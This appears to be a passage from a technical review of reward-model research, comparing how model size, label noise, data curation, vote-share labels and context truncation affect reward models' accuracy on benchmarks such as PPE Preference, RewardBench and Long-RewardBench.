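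The regression is less reliable on tests that researchers constructed, because it fits its weights to the same labels it is evaluated on. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.9% on the chat part of RM-Bench without style control and 78.3% with it. The inserted errors may have consistently made the wrong answers longer or consistently made them shorter, so the regression could have identified many of them from length alone. PPE Preference has about 16,000 real votes, far too many for five weights to overfit, and the correction changed the fine-tuned models' scores there by only 0.5 to 3 points.

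### What style leaves unexplained

Style control explains why a model with 72 billion parameters looked no better than one with 7 billion on Arena votes. It doesn't explain why more pairs failed to help, which the researchers call an open question. They suspect that forum votes and the subjective tests also conflict in other ways.

Noise in the test labels may be part of the explanation, but it can't be the main limit. The paper does show some votes that look like plain mistakes. In one case, the voter chose a false proof about divisibility over an answer with a correct counterexample, and WorldPM scored the counterexample higher. But a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 million StackExchange pairs scored 63.1% on PPE Preference, while Liu and colleagues reached 77.3% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so much higher accuracy was possible despite the noise.

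Cleaning the forum labels doesn't help much either. Wang, Lin and colleagues used two strong reward models, separately and together, to filter out StackExchange pairs whose labels contradicted the models' predictions. The score on PPE Preference rose from 63.1% to 63.7% at best. A model trained on pairs that a filter had discarded scored only about 38%, well below chance. They conclude that the discarded labels express genuine preferences in the opposite direction. The low score doesn't show this, because a filter that selects labels contradicting a good reward model will collect wrong answers even if all those labels are random errors.

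The most likely explanation is therefore that StackExchange voters and Chatbot Arena visitors reward partly different things. Training on more forum votes improves the prediction of forum votes, but beyond about 3 million pairs it does little to directly improve results on the subjective tests.

### From 7 to 72 billion parameters after fine-tuning

In practice, a developer would fine-tune a model like WorldPM on more suitable preference data before using it. The researchers fine-tuned both WorldPM and ordinary Qwen2.5 models on HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (about 100,000 pairs with AI labels) and a mixture called RLHFlow (about 800,000 pairs). The ordinary models serve as controls and allow a clean comparison between 7 and 72 billion parameters, a difference of 3.4 doublings.

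The table gives accuracy with style control. MMLU-Pro is the part of PPE Correctness with questions from many academic subjects. The first three columns of numbers are for models without WorldPM, and the last two give the points gained by starting from WorldPM.

| Test and fine-tuning data | 7B (%) | 72B (%) | Points per doubling | Gain from WorldPM, 7B | Gain from WorldPM, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
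| PPE Preference, HelpSteer2 | 63.3 | 64.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| PPE Preference, UltraFeedback | 63.2 | 65.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| PPE Preference, RLHFlow | 66.2 | 68.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, HelpSteer2 | 63.6 | 70.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, UltraFeedback | 65.6 | 72.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, RLHFlow | 68.0 | 79.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

Accuracy on human votes rose with size, by 1.4 to 2.0 points in total. Each difference has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so none of the three gains is likely to be due to chance. But the gain of 0.4 to 0.6 points per doubling is less than half the 1.4 points per doubling that Liu and colleagues' Qwen3 models achieved between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The two series differ in backbone and data, so this is only rough evidence that gains per doubling shrink above 8 billion parameters.

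Changing the fine-tuning data had a larger effect than changing model size. Switching from HelpSteer2 to RLHFlow raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on PPE Preference by 2.9 points. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on RLHFlow outscored the 72-billion-parameter models trained on the other two datasets.

Style control also affects the measured gain from scale. Without it, increasing model size from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised PPE Preference scores by 0.2 points with HelpSteer2, 1.2 with UltraFeedback and 2.1 with RLHFlow. A plausible reason for the larger gain with RLHFlow is that it has enough pairs to teach a model the common preference for longer answers, which leaves less for style control to add. Someone who had run only the HelpSteer2 experiment, without style control, would have concluded that size makes no difference to how accurately a model predicts human preference.

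Each doubling of model size raised the average score over the five parts of PPE Correctness by 0.3 points with HelpSteer2, 1.1 with UltraFeedback and 1.5 with RLHFlow. MMLU-Pro showed the largest gain of the five parts with every dataset, at 2.0 to 3.3 points per doubling. That is several times the gain on human votes, but MMLU-Pro alone overstates the contrast between correctness and human votes. With 7,000 fine-tuning pairs, the average gain on correctness was about as small as the gain on human votes, and with 800,000 it was about two and a half times the gain on human votes.

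Disagreement among voters explains part of that difference. If each vote matches the majority's view 84% of the time, a gain of 0.6 points in measured accuracy corresponds to about 0.9 points in matching the majority, which is still well below 1.5. Larger models have more of the knowledge needed to choose correct answers to academic questions, but many votes on chat answers may not depend on such knowledge.

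Starting from WorldPM raised accuracy in all twelve comparisons in the table, although the smallest gains on MMLU-Pro are well within sampling error. Training on the 15 million forum pairs therefore helped the models predict Arena votes after fine-tuning, even though the loss on those votes had stopped falling during preference pretraining. The 72-billion-parameter model gained at least as much on PPE Preference as the 7-billion one, so preference pretraining did not make up for small size on this test.

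On OffsetBias, an adversarial test of whether a model can recognise a polished answer that misses the point, pretraining on WorldPM's 15 million forum pairs improved accuracy more than a tenfold increase in parameters did. After fine-tuning on HelpSteer2, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.8% without style control, and starting from WorldPM raised this to 82.4%. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 76.3% without WorldPM.

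The researchers also fine-tuned copies of the 72-billion-parameter model saved after 5, 10 and 15 million pairs. Much of the benefit had appeared by 5 million. Further pairs improved the PPE Correctness average most consistently, while the subjective scores fluctuated.

These experiments can't show how much of the benefit comes from the votes. The 15 million pairs contain about 30 billion tokens of mostly technical discussion, which the control models never read. Training a control to predict the next token on the same text, without the votes, would separate the effect of the votes from the effect of the additional text.

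### Falling loss without rising accuracy

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, replaced forum votes with the task of recognising whether two answers came from the same language model. In their method, POLAR, the reward model takes a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and gives a higher score when the same model wrote both answers. Each training example has two answers from one language model and one from another, and the Bradley-Terry loss compares the score of the matching pair with that of the mismatched pair.

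In a second stage, people rank three answers to a prompt. The best one becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. Unlike ordinary reward models, it therefore needs a good reference answer for every prompt when it is used.

For the first stage, the researchers trained five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted a power law to the validation loss L as a function of the number of parameters N:

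L = 0.9 · N^−0.0425

The fit is very close, with an R² of 0.989. Doubling N reduces the loss by 2.9% (2^−0.0425 ≈ 0.971). If the law still holds beyond a billion parameters, a 7-billion-parameter model should have a loss 5.6% lower than a 1.8-billion-parameter one.

Dou and colleagues built reward models of both sizes and found that they predicted preferences about equally well. On RMB's science and technology questions, which have GPT-4 labels, the two scored within 1.3 points of each other.

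One reason for the difference is that the power law describes a different task, telling which language model wrote an answer. A model can get better at this without getting better at predicting which answer people will prefer.

Loss can also change while accuracy on the same labels stays the same. Suppose a reward model orders 70 of 100 pairs correctly and assigns a probability of 60% to the higher-scored answer in every pair. Its average loss is 0.632. Raising that probability to 70% lowers the loss to 0.611, a reduction of 3.4%, which is more than POLAR's power law predicts for a doubling in size. Raising it to 90% increases the loss to 0.765, worse than the 0.693 from giving both answers equal probability. Accuracy is 70% in all three cases because the order of the answers in each pair doesn't change.

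The same arithmetic applies to WorldPM, whose loss on some subjective tests increased during training. Part of the increase could come from the model being overconfident on unfamiliar pairs rather than ordering them less accurately. The style-control comparison avoids this problem because it refits α, which rescales the scores.

As with several of the experiments on size, the larger POLAR model was more useful in reinforcement learning than its accuracy suggested. Dou and colleagues used both sizes to train four language models, which they tested on 20 benchmarks. All four averaged higher scores with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. Similarly, reward models trained only on human rankings, without the first stage, remained competitive at predicting preferences, but the language model trained with them scored 2.4 to 3.2 points lower.

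### Learning rewards from ordinary web text

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained on web pages about mathematics, without votes or sampled answers. They split the text into passages, each with a beginning of 512 tokens and a continuation of 1,024. The true continuation counts as the preferred answer, and the continuations of the other passages in the same batch count as rejected. With 32 passages per batch, each beginning gives 31 comparisons. The whole training run used 11 million tokens, compared with WorldPM's 30 billion.

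For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the method raised the average score on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points and the mathematics score by up to 16.1, compared with the same backbone with a random, untrained score head. The method worked much better when the cuts could fall in the middle of a sentence. The researchers think this is because more of the rejected continuations then came from the same document, so ruling them out required close reading.

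Larger backbones scored higher in both model families. The Llama models scored 33.2% with 1 billion parameters and 36.2% with 3 billion, and the Qwen2.5 models scored 46.2% with 3 billion and 57.0% with 7 billion. At 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 scored 10 points higher than Llama, which is over three times the gain from 1 to 3 billion within Llama. But the Qwen models had already received chat training and the Llama models had not, so the gap between the families is not purely due to pretraining.

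All these scores are low compared with the 74.7% scored by Liu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which was trained on 26 million curated pairs. Web text is more promising as a first stage before ordinary preference training. Fan and colleagues trained three versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same mixture of preference datasets. On RewardBench 2, the plain pretrained model gained 6.5 points, the one first trained on web text gained 10.4, and Meta's chat version gained 13.1. Most reward models already start from a chat model, so it is unclear how much the web-text stage would add for them. None of these tests measures agreement with human votes.

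### Values inherited from the backbone

Pretraining also influences which answers a reward model scores highly. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used ten leading reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", and with communion, such as "friends". Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did.

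The same difference appears in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma language models assign to these words, both before and after chat training. It therefore predates any reward model training.

To see whether preference data removes the gap between model families, the researchers trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on identical data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, then stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. In separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data left a smaller gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Even that many did not close the gap between Qwen and either of the other two families.

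Most of the laboratories' early experiments used fewer than 100,000 pairs, so their reward models may have kept much of what the backbone preferred. This matters little for comparisons within one family, unless the bias changes with size. Christian and colleagues find signs that it does. They compare the probability p that a Gemma model gives a word with the probability q that a Llama model gives it, using the score:

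½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

The score is positive for words that Llama favours, and the first factor keeps very rare words from dominating. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma models from 2 to 27 billion parameters with Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. The gap grew with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, with the size of the Llama model. However, a larger model can widen the gap just by being more certain of its favourite word, because the score increases with the probabilities. The comparison covers only language models, since the researchers did not train reward models of different sizes.

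They also did not measure how the bias affects pairwise accuracy. A preference among one-word answers may have little effect when a reward model compares two full-length answers to an ordinary prompt.

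## Experiments that change the labels instead of the model

If a reward model becomes more accurate when it trains on better labels, its size was not what limited its accuracy before. Several groups have run experiments that keep the backbone fixed and change the preference data, by flipping labels on purpose, having people check them, or recording how strongly raters preferred an answer.

Nearly all of these experiments change only the training labels. A model trained on enough pairs can still learn which answers people prefer despite random noise in those labels, so the noise doesn't cap accuracy as it does in a test set.

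### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and that someone then flips a share ρ of the labels at random. A label favours A if the rater chose A and nobody flipped it, or if the rater chose B and somebody did:

P(label favours A) = 0.8(1 − ρ) + 0.2ρ = 0.5 + 0.3(1 − 2ρ)

This is above 0.5 whenever ρ is below 0.5, so A stays the more common choice. But its lead shrinks, so detecting it takes more labels. The last column of the table shows how many labels it takes to be as sure that A is more popular as one would be without flips.

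| Labels flipped | Labels that favour A | Bradley-Terry score difference | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 9.2 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 38.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

The same principle applies to a reward model, but it usually trains on each pair only once, so it has to average over similar pairs instead of repeated votes.

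Systematic errors don't average out. Suppose the worse answer is longer in 40% of pairs, and raters choose it in three quarters of those pairs but make no other mistakes. Again 30% of the labels are wrong, but now most of the labels in a recognisable group of pairs are wrong, so a model that learns the labels perfectly will get that whole group wrong. With unlimited data, it would pick the better answer in only 60% of pairs, compared with 100% after random flips.

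### Flipping labels on purpose

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped random labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They conclude that accuracy holds up until 30 to 40% of labels are flipped. The table shows the percentage of its peak accuracy that each model kept with 30% of labels flipped.

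| Backbone | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS Arena | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9 | 93.3 | 94.6 | 84.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 90.7 |

These percentages overstate how robust the models were, because random guessing would still score 50%, which is much of a model's peak accuracy. A model that peaked at 70% and kept 88.6% of that accuracy would score 62%, losing 8 of its 20 points above chance. The losses were small on UltraFeedback and the Arena data, but some of the losses on HH-RLHF were not small.

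The table provides no evidence that larger models handle random noise better. Excluding the chat version, the plain 7-billion-parameter model lost the most on all four datasets. The chat version did much better on HH-RLHF, but Meta had already trained it on part of that dataset.

Flipping labels affected the models' confidence more clearly. As the share of flipped labels rose, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as they should when the labels carry less information. With UltraFeedback, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of the labels were flipped, so the original model had probably been overconfident. The probabilities moved towards 50% fastest with HH-RLHF and the Arena data. Shen and colleagues suggest that the HH-RLHF labels may have been noisier to begin with.

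Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar experiment on HH-RLHF with DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, about what the calculation above predicts. The flips nearly double the number of labels needed, raising it by a factor of 1.9, and Bai and colleagues found that doubling the data added about 1 point of accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

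The average gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer shrank much faster. DeBERTa's gap halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped, and Gemma's when 32.6% were. Wu suggests that the larger model's capacity made it more robust. But the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, and a slower decline isn't clearly an advantage. If a model's scores tracked the evidence in the labels exactly, the gap would halve by the time 25% of labels were flipped, and Gemma's shrank more slowly than that.

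Flips also did far more damage on close calls. Wu reversed 30% of the labels, once on the pairs with the largest score gaps and once on those with the smallest. Reversing the clear cases left most of the signal intact, while reversing the close calls nearly destroyed it in both models. This is worrying because real raters presumably make most of their mistakes on close calls. But the experiment exaggerates the harm that ordinary indecision would do, because raters who can't tell two answers apart will choose at random and get about half of those pairs wrong, whereas Wu reversed all of them.

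The noise in real training labels is hard to measure. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* gives estimates from 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF to 48% in SHP, a collection of Reddit preferences. Its estimate for HH-RLHF is 39%, which can't be a rate of random error, because then no model could match more than 61% of held-out labels from the same source. Anthropic's larger reward models matched about 72% on the helpfulness part. The estimates come from software that flags labels a classifier rates as unlikely. Each answer is assessed on its own, so a good answer that lost to an even better one can count as mislabelled. Anything the classifier failed to learn also counts as noise.

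### Skywork's curation experiments

Liu and colleagues on the Skywork team tried improving the labels. They started from a reward model trained on a small set of carefully filtered pairs, then added more data from an early 16-million-pair version of their collection. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not raise the average benchmark score above the starting model's. With curated pairs, the score kept rising as the dataset grew, and the largest gains came when the most pairs were added.

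Random errors can't easily explain why the 12 million pairs didn't help. That many pairs should have helped unless close to half of their labels were wrong. It is more likely that the labels shared consistent biases, or that the pairs added little for a model that had already learned the basics. Language models had labelled much of the public data, and a language model biased toward long or polished answers will apply that bias to every pair.

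A smaller experiment compared three ways for people to check the labels. The same annotators worked on three similar sets of pairs, and each resulting reward model's score was its average over several benchmarks.

| What the annotators had | Average score (%) | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new checks | 71.0 | – |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
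| Also a description of the task and guidelines for that pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and help with running code | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the experiment, Liu and colleagues trained models on each of the three sets and found differences of up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided checking could therefore be due to chance, but the 3.2-point gain is unlikely to be. In a separate comparison, letting language models filter the pairs without human guidance added 0.1 points.

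These gains provide little evidence of how well the model predicts taste. A search engine helps an annotator find a factual error, and running a program shows whether it works, but neither reveals which of two condolence letters people would prefer. Most of the benchmarks in the average measure the same kind of correctness, and only PPE Preference uses ordinary users' votes. The experiment shows that labels can limit a reward model's accuracy, mainly on questions where the label can be right or wrong.

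Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels that human or AI annotators had rejected and added those discarded pairs back, which raised scores at every stage. This put more of the annotators' judgments in the training data, so the gain is further evidence that those judgments were better than the original labels.

### A 1.7-billion model against a 70-billion one

The Skywork study's reward model with 1.7 billion parameters had a higher average score than the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion.

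| Benchmark | Skywork, 1.7B (%) | INF-ORM, 70B (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 67.6 | 64.2 | +3.4 |
| PPE Correctness | 70.5 | 64.4 | +6.1 |
| RMB | 78.1 | 70.5 | +7.6 |
| RM-Bench | 78.7 | 75.4 | +3.3 |
| JudgeBench | 72.9 | 70.2 | +2.7 |
| RewardBench 1 | 90.3 | 95.1 | −4.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 68.3 | 76.5 | −8.2 |
| Average | 75.2 | 73.8 | +1.4 |

The small model scored higher on five of the seven benchmarks, though its lead on JudgeBench is within sampling error. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to data quality. But the two models also differ in the amount of training data, the backbone (Qwen3 is newer than Llama 3.1) and the training settings, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show that size no longer matters, because nobody trained the 70-billion-parameter model on the new data, and the larger models within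 the Skywork series still scored higher.

The ranking also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The 70-billion-parameter model kept a clear lead on both versions of RewardBench, so an average with more weight on those two tests would have put it first. RewardBench 1 was the standard test for open reward models for years, and Liu and colleagues found that 16 of its top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data.

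The comparison does show that a very small model can reach 64% on PPE Preference. Skywork's smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 65.3%, slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter model. The large model's score therefore can't have been the limit of its capacity.

A comparison at a single model size supports this. Skywork's previous reward model on Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.2% on PPE Preference, and the new one on the same backbone scored 77.3%. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer, the score rose from 49.3% to 86.5%. The 15-point gain on PPE Preference is almost three times what Skywork's Qwen3 series gained between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The quality and quantity of the training data changed together here too, and the new model's score is the one that raised doubts about whether that data included benchmark pairs. But even a third of the gain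 would be about as large as the effect of size in the Qwen3 series.

### Varying noise and size together

The experiments so far mostly change either the labels or the model size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varies both, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. The large model scored 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300,000 pairs. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters then learned from labels based on these scores. In the clean version, the researchers always labeled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. In the noisy version, they drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

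Labels this noisy would limit accuracy to 66.4%, which is probably lower than the limit for most human preference data, so the test is demanding.

The study measures best-of-N selection instead of pairwise accuracy. Each small model picked the best of up to 8,192 answers, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored the picks. The highest gain over a random answer grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons. This is because the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so a model trained on them can't learn to find anything much better than the best of 2M. √(log M) grows slowly, rising by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

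The noisy labels produced curves of the same shape at both sizes tested, 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The law explained about 95% of the variation at the smaller size and 96% at the larger. With clean labels, it explained 99% at both. These figures measure how well the law fits each curve, not whether noise hurt the larger model less. The researchers did no run with noisy labels at 4 billion parameters.

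The clean version would be a good test of capacity if researchers also measured pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs. Its labels contain no disagreement, so the highest possible accuracy is 100%, and any remaining errors must come from the model's small size or too little data.

The effect of label noise also depends on the training method. Sun and Shen simulated raters who got between 5% and 38% of 40,000 labels wrong, and trained small networks on the text representations of language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The standard Bradley-Terry loss worked best only when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. With noisier labels, performance fell less for a simple classifier that judges each answer separately as a winner or a loser. A reward model's poor result on noisy data may therefore be partly due to its loss function.

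Their analysis also shows why careful raters may not be enough. If raters find it harder to choose between answers of similar quality, using answers that vary more in quality can improve the labels as much as having more skilled raters judge the original answers. In one example, raters label 67.5% of pairs correctly, and doubling the standard deviation of answer quality raises that to 77.8%.

### Graded labels and vote shares

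A label can record the share of raters who chose an answer, such as 0.8, or how strongly a rater preferred it, instead of a single winner.

Fang and colleagues compared vote shares with majority labels on Llama backbones of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ordinary Bradley-Terry models trained on two datasets with several raters per pair.

| Training data and size | PPE Preference, vote shares | PPE Preference, majority | RewardBench 1, vote shares | RewardBench 1, majority |
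|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 55.6 | 56.2 | 44.7 | 58.6 |
| MultiPref, 3B | 59.3 | 57.1 | 71.7 | 75.9 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 60.4 | 59.9 | 72.6 | 69.0 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 59.0 | 59.0 | 69.1 | 64.8 |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | 60.9 | 60.3 | 79.4 | 77.7 |

The results give no reason to think that small models gain more or less from vote shares than large ones do, because the benefit varies erratically with model size. On RewardBench 1, vote shares seem to help more as models grow with MultiPref, but less with HelpSteer3. On PPE Preference, the benefit with MultiPref was largest at 3 billion parameters.

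Model size had a steadier effect than label type. With vote shares from MultiPref, accuracy on PPE Preference rose by 4.8 points from 1 to 8 billion parameters, or 1.6 points per doubling, even though MultiPref has only about 8,000 pairs. Changing the label type at a fixed size changed that score by at most 2.2 points.

Training on vote shares did consistently improve the predicted probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. On PPE Preference, the MultiPref models trained on vote shares scored between 0.234 and 0.248 at the three sizes. Training on majority labels made the predicted probabilities far too extreme at every size, and those models scored between 0.275 and 0.295, worse than always predicting 50%.

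*Beyond Binary Preferences* tests graded labels, in which raters marked each pair from −3 to +3 on a seven-level scale, on three backbones with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Earlier methods turn the levels into fixed bonuses or weights that the developer chooses. The new method learns from the data how large a score difference each level represents. On RewardBench 1, its main version had the highest average in three of six combinations of backbone and dataset, and one of the older methods had the highest in the other three.

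The advantage was clearer against the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which ignores the levels. With Llama-3.1-8B, errors on RewardBench 1 fell from 433 to 282. So the strength of a preference contains useful information, at least for this model. The study includes no smaller or larger backbones, so it doesn't show whether the benefit depends on size.

The graded method also tolerated a common rater error. When the researchers moved every label by one level to imitate raters who use the scale differently, the average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. A model can adjust to raters who exaggerate or understate their preferences, as long as those raters still tend to favour the better answer.

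### What limits small models

For reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, the strongest evidence suggests that the quality and coverage of the training data limit accuracy. Better data raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on PPE Preference from 62% to 77%, and let a 0.6-billion-parameter model outperform one with 70 billion. When a model scores in the low 60s, it therefore makes sense to try better data before training a larger model.

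Random errors in the training labels are a less convincing explanation for the gains from curation. Models lost little accuracy until such errors became very common, and collecting more pairs makes up for them. Consistent errors are more harmful and probably explain more of the gains.

Model size still matters when the training data are good. Skywork's Qwen3 models all trained on the same 26 million pairs, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 5.3 points lower than the 8-billion-parameter model on PPE Preference. Better labels might raise the small model's score further, but they might raise the large model's score just as much. Researchers could test this by training both sizes on the same pairs, once with the original labels and once with corrected ones. A narrower gap with corrected labels would mean that poor labels had been holding the small model back more than the large one, while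 an unchanged or wider gap would mean that the small model lacked the capacity to do better.

None of these experiments improved the test labels, so they can't show how close any of the models came to the accuracy ceiling.

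## Experiments on context length

A reward model can read only a limited number of tokens. If a conversation is longer, the software truncates it, cutting off part of the text before the model computes a score. The people who chose between the answers could read everything, so truncation may remove the passage that decided their choice. For example, a reward model that reads only the first half of a long program cannot detect a bug in the last function, however many parameters it has.

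The effect of truncation on measured accuracy depends on how many pairs are too long. Suppose that 10% of test pairs exceed the limit, and that truncation lowers accuracy on those pairs from 70% to 60%. Overall accuracy then falls by 1 point, somewhat less than the 1.4 points that each doubling of model size added on human votes in Skywork's Qwen3 series. Even if size made no difference on the truncated pairs, the gain per doubling would only fall to about 1.3 points.

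### A token budget for one conversation

A scalar reward model takes the conversation with one answer at a time as input. Some other reward models take both answers in a single input and choose between them, so their context window must fit both.

Suppose a conversation has three rounds, with 100 tokens in each user message and 500 in each reply. In Anthropic's data, the two candidate replies in each round follow the same history. In Chatbot Arena, two models hold separate conversations with the same user, so their replies differ in every round.

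| Kind of pair | Tokens needed, one answer at a time | Tokens needed, both together |
|---|---|---|
| Shared history, two final replies | 1,800 | 2,300 |
| Two separate conversations | 1,800 | 3,300 |

With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the scalar model can read each conversation in full, but a model that reads both Arena conversations together loses more than a third of the text. If it also writes out its reasoning before its verdict, it needs an even longer context.

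Developers then have to decide what to cut. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, released over 55,000 conversations for a contest in predicting users' votes, and two entrants' write-ups describe opposite choices. Li's *LMSYS* describes the entry that came fourth out of 1,849 teams. It kept early rounds whole, shortened the first round that didn't fit, and dropped all later rounds. In the shortened round, the user's message could take up to 20% of the remaining space and each reply up to 40%. In the example above, the first round takes 1,100 of the 2,048 tokens, so each reply in the second round keeps 379 of its 500 tokens, and the third round is dropped.

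*This Repo is for Kaggle* instead split each conversation into blocks of complete rounds and trained only on the end of the conversation because, according to the write-up, incomplete replies can mislead the model. In the same example, the model would see only the third round. Which choice is better depends on whether voters judged the whole conversation or mainly the last exchange.

Neither write-up gives accuracy at more than one maximum length, so they don't show how much a longer limit improved accuracy. Li trained at 2,048 tokens and raised the limit to 3,072 for the final predictions, which suggests that Li expected some benefit. In the example, the higher limit would restore the whole second round and 348 tokens of each reply in the third. The entries also provide little evidence about model size, since both relied mainly on models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. According to Golubev's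 *Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions*, the winner also used a 9-billion-parameter model, which was trained to imitate much larger ones.

### Accepted length, training length and test length

Models often accept much longer inputs than those used in their reward model training. Li's backbone, Gemma-2-9B, accepts 8,192 tokens, four times the length used to train it for the contest. Liu and colleagues trained Skywork-Reward-V2 on inputs of up to about 16,000 tokens, but its Llama 3.1 backbone accepts 128,000. A model may run without an error on text far longer than its training inputs and still judge it badly.

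Answers in earlier reward model benchmarks are typically tens or hundreds of tokens long, according to *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026). Raising the context limit from 2,048 to 16,000 tokens makes no difference on items that short, so truncation probably has little effect on how accuracy varies with model size on those benchmarks.

### Accuracy by conversation turn

Of these measurements, only the one by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) uses human labels. They split a large held-out test set by how many exchanges came before the choice. Their reward models were slightly more accurate on the first turn, and accuracy was nearly constant after that.

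Accuracy didn't keep falling as histories grew longer, which suggests that longer histories didn't make the choice much harder to predict. But a typical conversation contained only about four comparisons, so most histories were short by current standards. The researchers also didn't vary how much of the history the model could read. Accuracy could stay flat whether the model used the history well or ignored it, provided that the history seldom determined which reply was better.

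*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) had language models answer messages from real conversations with all or only part of the earlier text. Answers written with less history were often about as good, according to an AI judge, because many follow-up messages contain enough instruction on their own. In conversations about mathematics, removing the model's own earlier replies even recovered some lost accuracy, perhaps because a premature answer had misled it. A reward model can presumably often recognise a good reply without the history too, in which case cutting early turns would reduce its accuracy only slightly. This is an inference from models that write answers, and nobody seems to have tested it on reward models.

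Bai and colleagues describe only in general terms how accuracy changed from turn to turn, and they do not compare this change across their seven model sizes. It is therefore unclear whether the small models lost more accuracy after the first turn than the large ones did.

### Judging answers about long documents

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced Long-RewardBench, a benchmark for much longer inputs. It has 1,000 pairs and 900 rankings of two to four answers, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Its tasks include summaries, citations, code and questions about documents. The labels come from automatic measures, such as how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so the benchmark does not test human preference. The researchers often produced the worse answer by damaging the model's input, for instance by removing up to half of the source document for some summaries.

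The table gives accuracy on pairs, in percent, by context length in thousands of tokens. All the models are generative.

| Model | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J, 7B | 65.4 | 55.0 | 27.4 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| Con-J after long-context training | 65.4 | 55.4 | 54.8 | 48.2 | 52.6 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 48.5 | 50.3 | 48.6 | 37.2 | 38.8 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, after long-context training | 62.7 | 52.4 | 54.8 | 54.7 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
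| Gemma 2, 27B | 44.0 | 13.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 74.9 | 59.7 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 61.4 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 80.8 |

Poor judgment alone can't explain scores near zero, since random guessing would be right half the time. Gemma 2 accepts only 8,192 tokens, which explains its zeros. Con-J accepts about 32,000, yet its accuracy had already fallen to 27.4% at 16,000 tokens. Tang and colleagues found that generative models given long inputs often fail to produce a verdict in the required format, and they attribute most of the below-chance scores to this.

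The columns also contain different kinds of task. In the benchmark as a whole, questions about a single document make up 45% of the longest items but only 4% of the shortest. This may be why several models did better at 128,000 tokens than at 8,000.

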